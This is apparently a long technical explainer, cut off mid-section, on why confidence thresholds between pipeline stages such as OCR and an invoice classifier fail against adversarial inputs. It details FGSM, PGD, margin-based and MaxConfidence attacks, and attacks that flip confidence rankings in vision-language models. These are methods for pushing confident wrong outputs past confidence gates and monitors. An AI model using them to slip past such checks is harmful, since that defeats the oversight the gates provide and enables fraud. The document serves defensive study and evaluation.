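# Why the confidence of an upstream component does not reliably warn of adversarial input

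## How confidence thresholds are used between stages

Many AI systems run several models in sequence, each using the previous one's output. A camera image may go to an object detector and then to a driving planner. A scanned invoice may go to a text reader and then to software that files or pays it. An early stage is called an upstream component, and the stages that use its output are downstream of it. Most models return a confidence with each output, a number between 0 and 1 used as an estimate of how likely the output is to be right.

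Engineers use a component's confidence score to build gates. A gate accepts an output if its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise stops, passes the case to a person or raises an alert. Gates cope with many accidents, such as blur, sensor noise and bad scans. Whether low confidence can also serve as a fail-safe trigger, or tripwire, which should move the whole system to a safe state whenever a component is unreliable, depends on where the bad input comes from. Unlike accidental damage, deliberate changes can be adjusted to the threshold, because a fraudster can keep altering a document until it passes.

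### An invoice with two gates

Suppose a company pays its suppliers from scanned invoices. A text-recognition model converts each scan into text, a field classifier labels each string as, for example, an invoice number, total due or bank account, and the payment step sends the total to the account. The company puts a text gate after the recognition model and a field gate after the classifier. Each gate holds an invoice for a clerk when the model's confidence is below a threshold. The text gate holds an invoice when the recognition model reads a smudged digit as "8" with a confidence of 0.58, and the field gate holds one when the classifier splits its score between "total due" and "subtotal".

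Commercial products work in a similar way. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, a guide to its document-reading service, describes separate scores for the words on a page and the fields extracted from them. A score of 0.95 means that the prediction is likely right 19 times out of 20, and customers can use it to decide whether to accept a field automatically or send it to human review. Microsoft warns that the confidence of the text reading does not affect the confidence of the extracted fields, so customers should check both, although newer versions do include word scores in the field scores of custom models. The warning applies to chains in general. A classifier can give 0.99 to the label "total due" for the string 7,840.00 when the printed figure is 1,840.00, because the label is correct even though the number was misread.

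The appropriate threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. AWS's *Best Practices* for Textract, Amazon's document reader, suggest 90% or more for financial decisions and perhaps as little as 50% for archiving handwritten notes. Rossum, a maker of invoice software, chose a default of 0.975 for a feature it has since deprecated, and took this to mean that at most 2.5% of what went through automatically should be wrong. It also told customers that estimating accuracy correctly in all cases was an unsolved problem, and that they should experiment on their own documents. Even at a true error rate of 2.5% per field, about 22% of invoices with ten fields would contain an error, assuming the errors are independent. AWS also lets customers add review triggers that do not depend on confidence, such as a missing field or a random sample of forms.

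### From logits to a decision

A classifier produces one raw number for each possible label. These numbers are the logits, and they can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. With K labels and logits z₁ to z_K, the share of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The model's answer is the label with the largest share, and its confidence is usually that share. Suppose the field classifier gives a string logits of 3 for "total due", 2 for "subtotal" and 1 for "tax". The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the share for "total due" is 20.1/30.2, or about 0.67. If its logit were 5 instead of 3, its share would be about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.9, the field gate would stop the string in the first case and pass it in the second.

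Small changes in the logits can thus cause large changes in confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got answers with an average confidence of 91%. A classifier's scores for all the classes add up to 1, as probabilities do, but only comparing them with known answers can show whether they are accurate probabilities.

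### Setting the threshold

The usual rule compares the model's confidence κ(x) on input x with a threshold θ. The system returns the model's answer if κ(x) ≥ θ and "don't know" otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied this rule to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is informative, also lowers selective risk.

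To choose θ, the developer needs clean validation data, meaning labelled examples that are typical of normal use and that the model has not trained on. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure sorts these examples by confidence and uses binary search to find a threshold. At each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among accepted examples and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, to allow for chance in a finite sample. If the bound is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold to accept more examples. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and about 5,000 others to check it.

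| Target error rate | Coverage on the test images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

In these runs the bound holds with 99.9% probability, provided that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. A developer who cares more about workload than about a fixed error rate can instead choose the coverage first and set the threshold to match. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes how to estimate that threshold after training.

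A gate can miss an error by passing a wrong output, or raise a false alarm by stopping a correct one, which takes up a clerk's time. Moving the threshold trades missed errors against false alarms, so comparing two scores at a single threshold can mislead. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers every threshold. The curve plots the share of errors the gate catches against the share of correct outputs it stops, with one point for each threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random wrong output gets a more suspicious score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

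On ordinary test images, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong answers tended to get lower confidence than right ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. But the average confidence of the wrong answers was still 86%, 80% and 66%, respectively. A gate with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Among 1,000 invoice fields of which 50 are wrong, a gate that catches 90% of the errors and stops 10% of the correct fields raises 140 alarms, of which 95 are false.

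### What calibration promises

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. If a component is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs it scores 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other level. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) writes this as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for all p. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, outputs are grouped into bins by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each bin are averaged, weighted by the number of outputs in the bin.

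Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 110-layer image classifier was well above its accuracy. To correct this, they favoured temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, fitted on held-out data. A T above 1 brings the class probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence without changing the predicted label.

Calibration is a property of groups of outputs. If the field classifier is right 93% of the time and returns 0.93 for every string, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct outputs. Calibration is also established only for inputs like those used to fit it. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. A confidence of 0.9 that is accurate for clean office scans may be inaccurate for phone photographs taken in a warehouse.

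### Confidence under benign noise

Benign noise is degradation that nobody has optimised against the model, such as blur, sensor noise or a bad scan. There is reason to expect confidence to fall as this noise gets worse. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) describe a deep network as a filter for the features that separate its training classes. An input that lacks those features, or combines them oddly, tends to produce weaker and less familiar activity in the last layer. The logits then tend to be closer together, which lowers the largest softmax probability. Their account concerns unfamiliar images that no attacker has altered, but the reasoning plausibly extends to a digit half erased by blur.

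*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports a large early test of image classifiers on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the median calibration error across the distorted sets was 0.127. Temperature scaling on clean validation images cut the median to 0.049, but the error was still 0.18 or more in the worst quarter of the distorted sets. A threshold that keeps errors to 2% on clean images can therefore let through many more errors on distorted ones.

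Confidence does at least fall when accuracy falls, though by less than the loss of accuracy would warrant, and it falls much less for novelty in a clean image than for visible damage. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, compared image corruption with new kinds of thing within a known category, such as a species absent from the training photographs. They set the corruption to reduce a standard network's accuracy by as much as the new kinds did. Corruption lowered average confidence by 17.3 points, and the new kinds lowered it by only 9.9. On their largest dataset, where accuracy fell by about 30 points in both cases, confidence fell by 18.6 points for corruption and 10.8 for the new kinds. By analogy, the invoice gates should do better with a smudged page than with a clean one whose layout was absent from the classifier's training data.

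Confidence thresholds still miss some accidental degradation. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small models 100 food photographs with four possible answers each, under six kinds of degradation. The confidence score was the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. For one of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, this score had an AUROC of 0.91 under strong glare, where 13 of the 100 answers were wrong. (Some of the higher figures in the study rest on very few errors; the model made only one on clean images.) In severe low light, the model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about the level of guessing, but its confidence fell by less than 0.06. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of this size. The other model also failed in severe low light. Ferdous recommends checking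 image quality before the model wherever such images may occur.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image models are underconfident on clean photographs, so moderate corruption brings their confidence and accuracy closer together. Recalibrating on clean images improves calibration on those images and under mild corruption. But at the two highest levels of corruption, every recalibration method they tried left one of the three models, EVA, worse calibrated than it was with its original scores. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration error rises steadily with the severity of corruption for all the methods it compares, including its own. Under benign noise, then, a threshold usually still has some ability to separate good outputs from bad, but the error rate the developer calculated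 on clean data no longer applies.

### Inputs that somebody has chosen

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make a model err. In the standard version for images, the attack can change the image only up to a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε, which is often the largest change allowed to any single pixel. When ε is small, a person may see no difference between the original image and the altered one.

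Random noise within the same budget usually does little. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain the difference. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε·m·n. Random changes mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, they typically move the output by about ε·m·√n, which is a hundred times less for an image of 10,000 pixels. A test with random noise therefore shows very little about what an attacker could do with the same budget.

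Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its weights and its gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the model's loss, its measure of error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and often develops the attack on a substitute model. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) describes black-box attacks as generally weaker, and finds that ordinarily trained networks tend to give high confidence to their wrong answers on attacked images. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind, to fool both the model and the warning signal. Against the invoice system, the attacker would look for a scan that yields the wrong bank account and also scores above the thresholds of both gates.

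The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by ε in a single step, in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the allowed perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached similar losses, which suggested to them that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

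Confident errors occur even without an attacker. At the strictest setting in the CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.92% of the accepted images were misclassified. Such errors were rare because the test images came from the same source as the images used to set the threshold, but an attacker can use inputs from elsewhere. The text gate and the field gate both rely on the assumption that errors and low confidence occur together. A developer can check this assumption by counting errors, but only for the kinds of input in the sample.

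## Why attacked classifiers give confident wrong answers

A gate catches an error only if the classifier's confidence is low. Accidental damage often lowers confidence because it tends to bring the logits closer together. An attacker computes which direction to move the input, and can keep moving it past the point where the classifier is unsure, until it is confident in the wrong answer. A model small enough to work out by hand shows the difference.

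### A linear example

Suppose a classifier sorts images into two classes, A and B. Each image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, which is +0.01 for half of the pixels and −0.01 for the rest, and adds the results to get a single logit z. One logit is enough because a softmax over two classes depends only on the difference between their logits. The classifier answers A if z is positive and B if z is negative, with confidence 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)). A clean image of class A has z = 1, so the classifier answers A with confidence 0.73.

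Suppose blur halves the signal, so that z falls to 0.5. The answer is still A, now with confidence 0.62. Heavier blur brings z closer to 0 and the confidence closer to 0.5, but in this simplified example it never changes the sign of z. Real blur and noise do cause errors, but when they push z just below 0, the wrong answer has low confidence and the gate can stop it.

An attacker who knows the weights can lower every pixel with a positive weight by 0.04, about ten steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, and raise every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers z by 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004. If every pixel has room to change by that much, the 10,000 changes together lower z by 4, from 1 to −3, and the model outputs B with a confidence of 0.95. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move z by only 0.04, which leaves the confidence between about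 0.72 and 0.74. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 therefore passes the attacked image, which the model misclassifies, even though it stops the blurred image that the model classifies correctly.

The outcome depends on the attacker's budget:

| Change per pixel | Logit z | Answer | Confidence | Gate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A | 0.73 | passes |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | A | 0.62 | stops |
| 0.010 | 0 | tie | 0.50 | stops |
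| 0.015 | −0.5 | B | 0.62 | stops |
| 0.020 | −1 | B | 0.73 | passes |
| 0.030 | −2 | B | 0.88 | passes |
| 0.040 | −3 | B | 0.95 | passes |

With a budget of 0.015 per pixel, the classifier is as confident on the attacked image as on the blurred one. With a smaller budget, its wrong answer on the attacked image is less confident. The gate also forces the attacker to make a larger change, since just over 0.01 would flip the answer but passing the gate takes about 0.0185.

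The change per pixel needed to get a wrong answer past a confidence threshold θ rises slowly with θ. The attack has to lower z to −ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which takes a change of (1 + ln(θ/(1 − θ)))/100 per pixel. This is 0.032 for a threshold of 0.9, 0.056 for 0.99 and 0.079 for 0.999. Each of these thresholds would also reject the clean image, which has a confidence of 0.73.

The example assumes that the clean logit is small compared with what the weights could produce. If every pixel with a positive weight were white and every other pixel black, z would be 50. On an ordinary image the contributions mostly cancel, so z is small enough for an attack to outweigh. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this kind of linear behaviour as the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective*, objected that the logits of ordinary images also grow with the number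 of pixels, so a large number of pixels cannot be the whole explanation. If the clean image in the example had scored 30, the same attack would have lowered its score to 26, still safely in class A. Tanay and Griffin attributed the vulnerability to the angle of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the model's answer changes. This boundary can separate the training images correctly and still pass very close to them.

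The two accounts disagree about why the boundary is so near. For a gate, how far past the boundary an attack can go matters more, and under either account nothing makes the attack stop at the boundary.

### Confidence on the way to a wrong answer

Deep networks are not linear, so an attacker recomputes the best direction after every small step. Somewhere between the right answer and the wrong one, the two leading classes tie, and the confidence is at most 0.5. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, measured how long this low-confidence phase lasts. They attacked ResNet-50, a widely used classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, and averaged the results over 1,000 images with 100 steps each. Confidence in the wrong class jumped to almost 100% within a couple of steps. The remaining steps kept raising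 that class's logit but had no visible effect on the confidence.

Some attacks deliberately stop at the decision boundary. DeepFool, for example, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. This is a sensible way to measure how close the boundary is, but the gate then receives an input for which the model scores the top two classes almost equally.

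*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) compared DeepFool with attacks that do not stop so early. Its gate rejected an image if the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest was above a threshold, set at 0.25 for CIFAR-10. The attacks also had to get past a separate detector, a small network trained to recognise attacked images from the classifier's internal activity.

| CIFAR-10 images | Average confidence | Rejected by the gate |
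|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.5% | 7.2% |
| DeepFool | 73.7% | 63.2% |
| Fast sign attack | 79.2% | 37.7% |
| Attack limiting the overall size of the change (L2) | 96.7% | 5.5% |
| Attack limiting the number of pixels changed (L0) | 95.7% | 4.0% |

The gate rejected images from the last two attacks less often than clean images. A test with DeepFool alone would have made the gate look excellent, because on ImageNet, with a looser ratio of 0.5, it rejected 95.5% of the DeepFool images and 11.0% of the clean ones.

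One result from the same experiments favours the gate. When the attacks had to get past a different detector, which Lu and colleagues had designed to be hard to optimise against, the average confidence on CIFAR-10 fell to 69% for the L2 images and 74% for the L0 images. The gate then rejected 54% of the L2 images and 44% of the L0 images. An attack that has to meet several conditions may only reach a lower confidence. The size of the drop depends on how effective the attack's search is, and these figures come from attacks from 2017.

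An attacker can also set the confidence in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness*, proposed high-confidence adversarial examples as a test for defences. Their attack rewards the image until the logit of the target class leads every other logit by a margin κ, and only then does the reward level off. With K classes, a lead of κ guarantees a confidence of at least

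1/(1 + (K − 1)·exp(−κ)).

This is 0.94 for ten classes and κ = 5, and 0.96 for 1,000 classes and κ = 10. An attacker who knows the threshold can use the formula to calculate the margin. A larger margin usually requires a larger change to the image.

Many developers test a gate with ready-made software, so the software's default settings matter. CleverHans' *attacks module*, the documentation of a well-known library of attacks, lists a default margin of 0. The default attack is therefore not optimized to go beyond the boundary, and a gate tends to do better against it than against the same attack with a margin of 5 or 10.

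A very tight limit on how much an attacker can change an input can keep the attack near the decision boundary, but this can depend on the attack's direction. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) reports single-pixel attacks on a classifier that scored microscope images for mitosis, or cell division. Of 205 attacks on images without mitosis, 173 raised the score above 0.5 but none raised it above 0.95, so a gate at 0.95 would have stopped them all. Hiding a dividing cell is the more dangerous mistake, and of 3,749 attacks that attempted it, 3,407 brought the score below 0.5 and 895 brought it below 0.05. If a mitosis score of 0.05 counts as 0.95 confidence in "normal", the same gate would have passed about a quarter of these attacks.

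### Scores of exactly 1, and scores made to look weak

Once an attack has moved an input well past the decision boundary, the classifier's confidence no longer indicates how far past it the input is. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, started with a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as an arctic fox with a confidence of 0.99. They made three altered versions, all of which the network classified as a radio with a confidence of 1, although their radio logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among the genuine images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit was about 52 for any class and about 23 for "radio".

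This happens because computers store the softmax share with limited precision. The exact share is always below 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic the stored value rounds to 1 once the top logit leads a single rival by about 17. Raising the logit further doesn't change the stored value. The attack could change pixels by any amount within their valid range, so the logits of 4,000 show that the network can compute values that large, but not that a small change to an image would produce them.

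Limiting the logits can catch some of these images. The 2019 paper sets an upper limit for each class from the logits of genuine training images, and flags any image that exceeds it. The limit is the 75th percentile plus k times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. With k between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the dataset and network, it flagged no genuine image. For one ImageNet network, 89% of the range of logits that the attacks could reach lay above the limit, compared with 26% for a small network that reads handwritten digits. But Ozbulak and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about the limit can stay below it. The attacker loses little by doing so, since genuine images already reach a confidence of 0.99 with logits well inside the normal range.

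Ozbulak and colleagues also showed that a strong attack can look weak if it raises the logits of two wrong classes together. If those logits are 60.4 and 60 and every other logit is below 20, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60, although the right answer gets almost no probability. In a test with 2,000 images, they made attacked images of this kind on one network, VGG-16, and tried them on another, ResNet-50. Confidence on the first network stayed at about 0.6 as the attack went on, while the share of images that the second network also misclassified kept rising. Raising more than two classes together could lower the confidence further.

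A gate at 0.7 would stop such an image, so the disguise does not help a fraudster who needs an invoice to pass. But it makes the score unreliable for diagnosis, because the number alone does not show why confidence is low. A clerk who sees a confidence of 0.60 may reasonably suspect a smudge, and a researcher may conclude that the attack barely worked.

### Searching for the most confident error

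Ordinary PGD is not the best attack on a gate, because it raises the model's loss, which only requires lowering the probability of the right class. It can bring that probability to zero and still leave two wrong classes with 0.5 each, so that the gate stops the image. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot designed an attack called MaxConfidence for models that use a confidence threshold as a defence. For each wrong class, it searches for the permitted change that gives that class the highest probability, then keeps the most confident result. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image.

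CleverHans shows that if each search finds the true maximum, the attack achieves the highest possible failure rate at every threshold above 0.5. Let c(x) be the highest probability that any wrong class can reach when the attacker changes image x within the budget. The attacker can get a wrong answer accepted at threshold t if and only if c(x) ≥ t, because no permitted change can produce a wrong answer with confidence above c(x). The failure rate at t is therefore the share of images with c(x) ≥ t. One attacked copy of each image is enough to calculate this rate for all thresholds above 0.5, so the attacker does not need to know which threshold the developer has chosen.

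The limit is 0.5 because a class with more than half of the probability is always the model's answer. Below 0.5, the argument can fail. Suppose one permitted change gives a wrong class 0.45 and the right class 0.55, while another gives the wrong class 0.40, the right class 0.35, and a third class the rest. MaxConfidence would choose the first image because 0.45 is higher than 0.40, but the model still classifies that image correctly. The model misclassifies the second image, and a gate at 0.4 would pass it.

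In the linear example the search is easy, because there is one wrong class and one best direction. With a budget of 0.04, c(x) is 0.95, so the model fails at every threshold up to 0.95. In a deep network, a gradient-based search is not guaranteed to find the maximum, so the measured failure rate is a lower limit. A gate that survives one attack may still fail against another with the same budget.

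### Measurements on standard image classifiers

For networks trained in the ordinary way, plain PGD is enough to defeat the gate. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, trained a small residual network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and set a confidence threshold to keep at least 95% of correctly classified images. On clean images, the gate raised accuracy from 95.36% to 98.40%, cutting the error rate by about two thirds. When they attacked the test images with ten steps of PGD, accuracy was 0.22% on all the attacked images and 0.18% on those the gate accepted.

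Pang and colleagues also tried a threshold on the probability of the *true* class, which requires knowing the answer. Under the same attack, every image it accepted was correctly classified. This follows from the confidence of the errors, since a wrong class with probability 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for the true one. It also means that the network does not give the true class a substantial second-highest score from which a better rule could recover it.

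Grabinski and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 71 networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench that had been trained to resist attacks. They paired each architecture with a conventional version trained without attacked images or extra data. They recorded the confidence of right and wrong answers on clean images, images attacked with PGD, and images attacked with Square, a black-box attack that makes random changes within its budget until the predicted label changes. Most of the networks were for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

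On clean images, both kinds of network ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well. Under PGD the conventional networks became more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, on both datasets. The paper gives the AUROC for two conventional CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |

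An AUROC of 0.094 means that the ranking is almost completely reversed. Flipping the gate to reject the *most* confident answers would reject most of the clean images too.

Part of the reversal occurs because PGD pushes every image towards an error, which moves even the images it fails to flip closer to the boundary. If the attack lowers every logit by 4 in the linear example, an image that started at 6 ends at 2 and is still right, with a confidence of 0.88. An image that started at 1 ends at −3 and is wrong, with a confidence of 0.95. There may also be very few right answers left. On ImageNet, the conventional ResNet-50 got none of 10,000 images right under PGD, and an AUROC cannot be calculated without any right answers.

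A deployed gate receives mostly clean inputs and a few attacked ones, so Grabinski and colleagues also compared the networks' confidence in right answers on clean images with their confidence in wrong answers on attacked ones. The conventional networks' confidence completely failed to separate the two under PGD and partly separated them under Square. The robust networks did much better under PGD, the kind of attack most of them had been trained on.

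Square stops when the label flips, so like DeepFool it is not designed to move the input far beyond the boundary. This stopping rule may explain as much of the difference in results as the lack of access to the model does. The Square results therefore don't establish that an attacker without access can't beat the gate. Such an attacker, if able to see the confidence score, could keep making random changes and retain those that raise it.

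A network can have low confidence in all its answers and still be poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A few of the networks, including two conventional ones, were much less confident than the rest because of their design. One design rescales the features inside the network, and another averages three networks. Their confidence was low for right answers as well, and it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the other networks' confidence did.

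The calibration errors in the same paper need more caution. The paper reports an average of about 0.67 on clean images for the conventional CIFAR-10 networks, although most of them were around 95% accurate. Under the usual definition, a network that accurate could have an error that large only if its average confidence were about 0.3 or less, but the paper's plots show that these networks were highly confident. The rankings do not depend on the 0.67 average.

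### Attacked images compared with noisy ones

Conventional CIFAR networks are more confident on attacked images than on noisy ones when the attack continues past the decision boundary, but this does not hold for all classifiers and attacks. In Lu and colleagues' tests, average confidence was higher on L2-attacked images than on clean ones, whereas blur and noise usually lower it. Grabinski and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images with common types of corruption, at the second-highest of five severities. Confidence still helped to identify the conventional networks' errors on these images, but under PGD those networks tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

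The statement is false for attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, such as DeepFool, and for the disguised images with a confidence of about 0.6. It can also be false when the budget is too small to move the input far past the boundary, as in the linear example with a budget below 0.015.

These experiments do not settle the question exactly. A fair test would take one network, choose a noise level that causes as many errors as the attack, and count how many errors of each kind pass the same confidence threshold. Under PGD, a conventional network's accuracy is close to zero, and noise strong enough to match that might obscure most of the image. Matching a weaker attack with moderate noise would be more informative for choosing a threshold.

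### Vision-language models in 2026

The classifiers in these studies are small by current standards, and many systems now use vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four of these models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Their attack changes the model's confidence but leaves every character of the answer the same. Galil and El-Yaniv had done the same to image classifiers in 2021.

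The linear example shows why this is possible. Suppose the model already misclassifies an image as B, with z = −0.5 and a confidence of 0.62. A change of 0.025 per pixel takes z to −3 and raises the confidence to 0.95, while the answer stays B. An attacker using this method only needs to find an input that the model already gets wrong and raise the confidence enough to pass the gate. In the invoice system, that input could be a scan on which the text reader already misreads the amount.

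For each model, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used three sets of questions about images, with 500 right and 500 wrong answers in each. The attacker had the model's gradients and could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The researchers tested seven ways of measuring confidence, including the probability of the words in the answer and small classifiers, called probes, that estimate from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right.

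On clean images, the median AUROC of the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. When the attacker raised the confidence of wrong answers and lowered that of right ones, the median fell to 0.09 or less in all twelve combinations. This assumes that the attacker knows which answers are wrong, which is plausible for someone who forges an invoice and knows what is printed on it. An attacker without that knowledge can use the model's original confidence as a guide, pushing high scores down and low scores up. The two measures tested this way had AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.46, still worse than guessing.

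They also simulated a gate based on the model's internal activity, set to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images. An attack on the word probabilities also worked against this gate and, in the worst combination, got 84.8% of the previously rejected wrong answers accepted. For one model, InternVL3.5-2B, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2% on a question set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When they adjusted for each model's normal error rate, the attacked gate did worse than accepting every answer in eight of the twelve combinations. When they attacked the gate directly, it did worse in all twelve.

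The attack could leave the model's answer unchanged but still alter the probabilities of the words it did not choose. To test whether the reversal depended on such changes, the researchers required the whole distribution over the next word to stay close to the original at every position. On average, 62% of the reversal remained for one of the probes, so most of the effect on that probe did not need a large shift in what the model was likely to write.

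Results were more mixed for longer answers of about 25 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The attack still reversed the ranking by word probability on all four models. Two probes fell below chance on Gemma and Molmo, but on InternVL and LLaVA they still had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62. None of the properties the researchers examined, such as model size, explained the difference. Even those scores are too weak for a gate that must catch most errors.

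The study also sheds light on how much access an attacker needs. The researchers gave the image, question and answer to a separate model, which judged whether the answer was right, and then gave the attacker more and more access to this judge:

| Attacker's access to the judge | Average AUROC of the judge |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None; attack made on the answering model | 0.571 |
| Sees only accept or reject | 0.601 |
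| Sees the score | 0.480 |
| Has the gradients | 0.287 |

Attackers needed only the judge's confidence score, not its gradients, to reduce its accuracy to about chance, though the judge was not very accurate to begin with. A system that shows its confidence to whoever submits the input therefore gives attackers useful information, and hiding the score helps protect it.

The attack has practical limits. The attacker needs the answering model's gradients, which anyone can compute if the model's weights are downloadable, and has to compute a new change for every image. Changes computed for one model did not work well on others. Saving the image again as a JPEG at quality 50 reduced the range over which the attack could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds, so a server that re-encodes every upload makes the attack harder.

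For vision-language models, a comparison of confidence under attack and under noise is still missing. Ferdous measured confidence under glare and low light but did not attack the models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used different models and compared attacked images with clean ones. They showed that an attacker can reverse the order of the confidence scores, but they did not test whether wrong answers score higher on attacked images than on equally damaging dark or blurred ones.

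## Text recognition: wrong words that pass as clean text

The text gate in the invoice system relies on a score from a text recogniser, which must output a string of unknown length. This is harder than an image classifier's task of choosing one label from a short list. An attacker who wants a particular wrong string must make the recogniser output every character of that string, including those that are unchanged from the original. This makes the attack harder, but when it succeeds, the score need not be low.

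### From a line image to a string

Text recognition software is usually called OCR, for optical character recognition. Older OCR programs cut a page into single characters and classified each one. Newer ones, such as version 4 of the open-source reader Tesseract, use a neural network that reads a whole line at a time. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes how Tesseract finds the blocks of text on a page, cuts them into lines and rescales each line. The network then outputs one set of probabilities for about every three pixels of the line's width. Each set covers 111 possible outputs, including letters, digits and punctuation.

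A line has more of these positions than characters, and nobody has marked where each character begins. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) deals with this by adding a blank symbol, which means that no new character starts at that position. To turn a sequence of symbols into text, the software merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks, so c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". Two identical characters in a row need a blank between them, as in 1, blank, 1 for "11", because 1, 1 would merge into "1".

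Several sequences can give the same text, and the probability of a text is the sum of theirs. Suppose a line has only two positions, and the only symbols are 1, 7 and blank:

| Position | 1 | 7 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Three sequences give the text "1": 1 and 1 (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), 1 and blank (0.24), and blank and 1 (0.05). The probability of "1" is therefore 0.59. The same sum for "7" gives 0.16. For an image x and a text t, the general formula is

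p(t | x) = Σ_a Π_i p(a_i | x),

where a runs over all the sequences that reduce to t, and a_i is the symbol at position i.

A real line has too many sequences to list. The simplest shortcut is to take the most likely symbol at each position, but this can give the wrong text. For example, if the blank has probability 0.6 and "1" has probability 0.4 at each of two positions, the shortcut outputs nothing, although "1" has a total probability of 0.64. Tesseract uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best sequences as it moves along the line and adds together the probabilities of those that give the same text.

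### Where word confidence comes from

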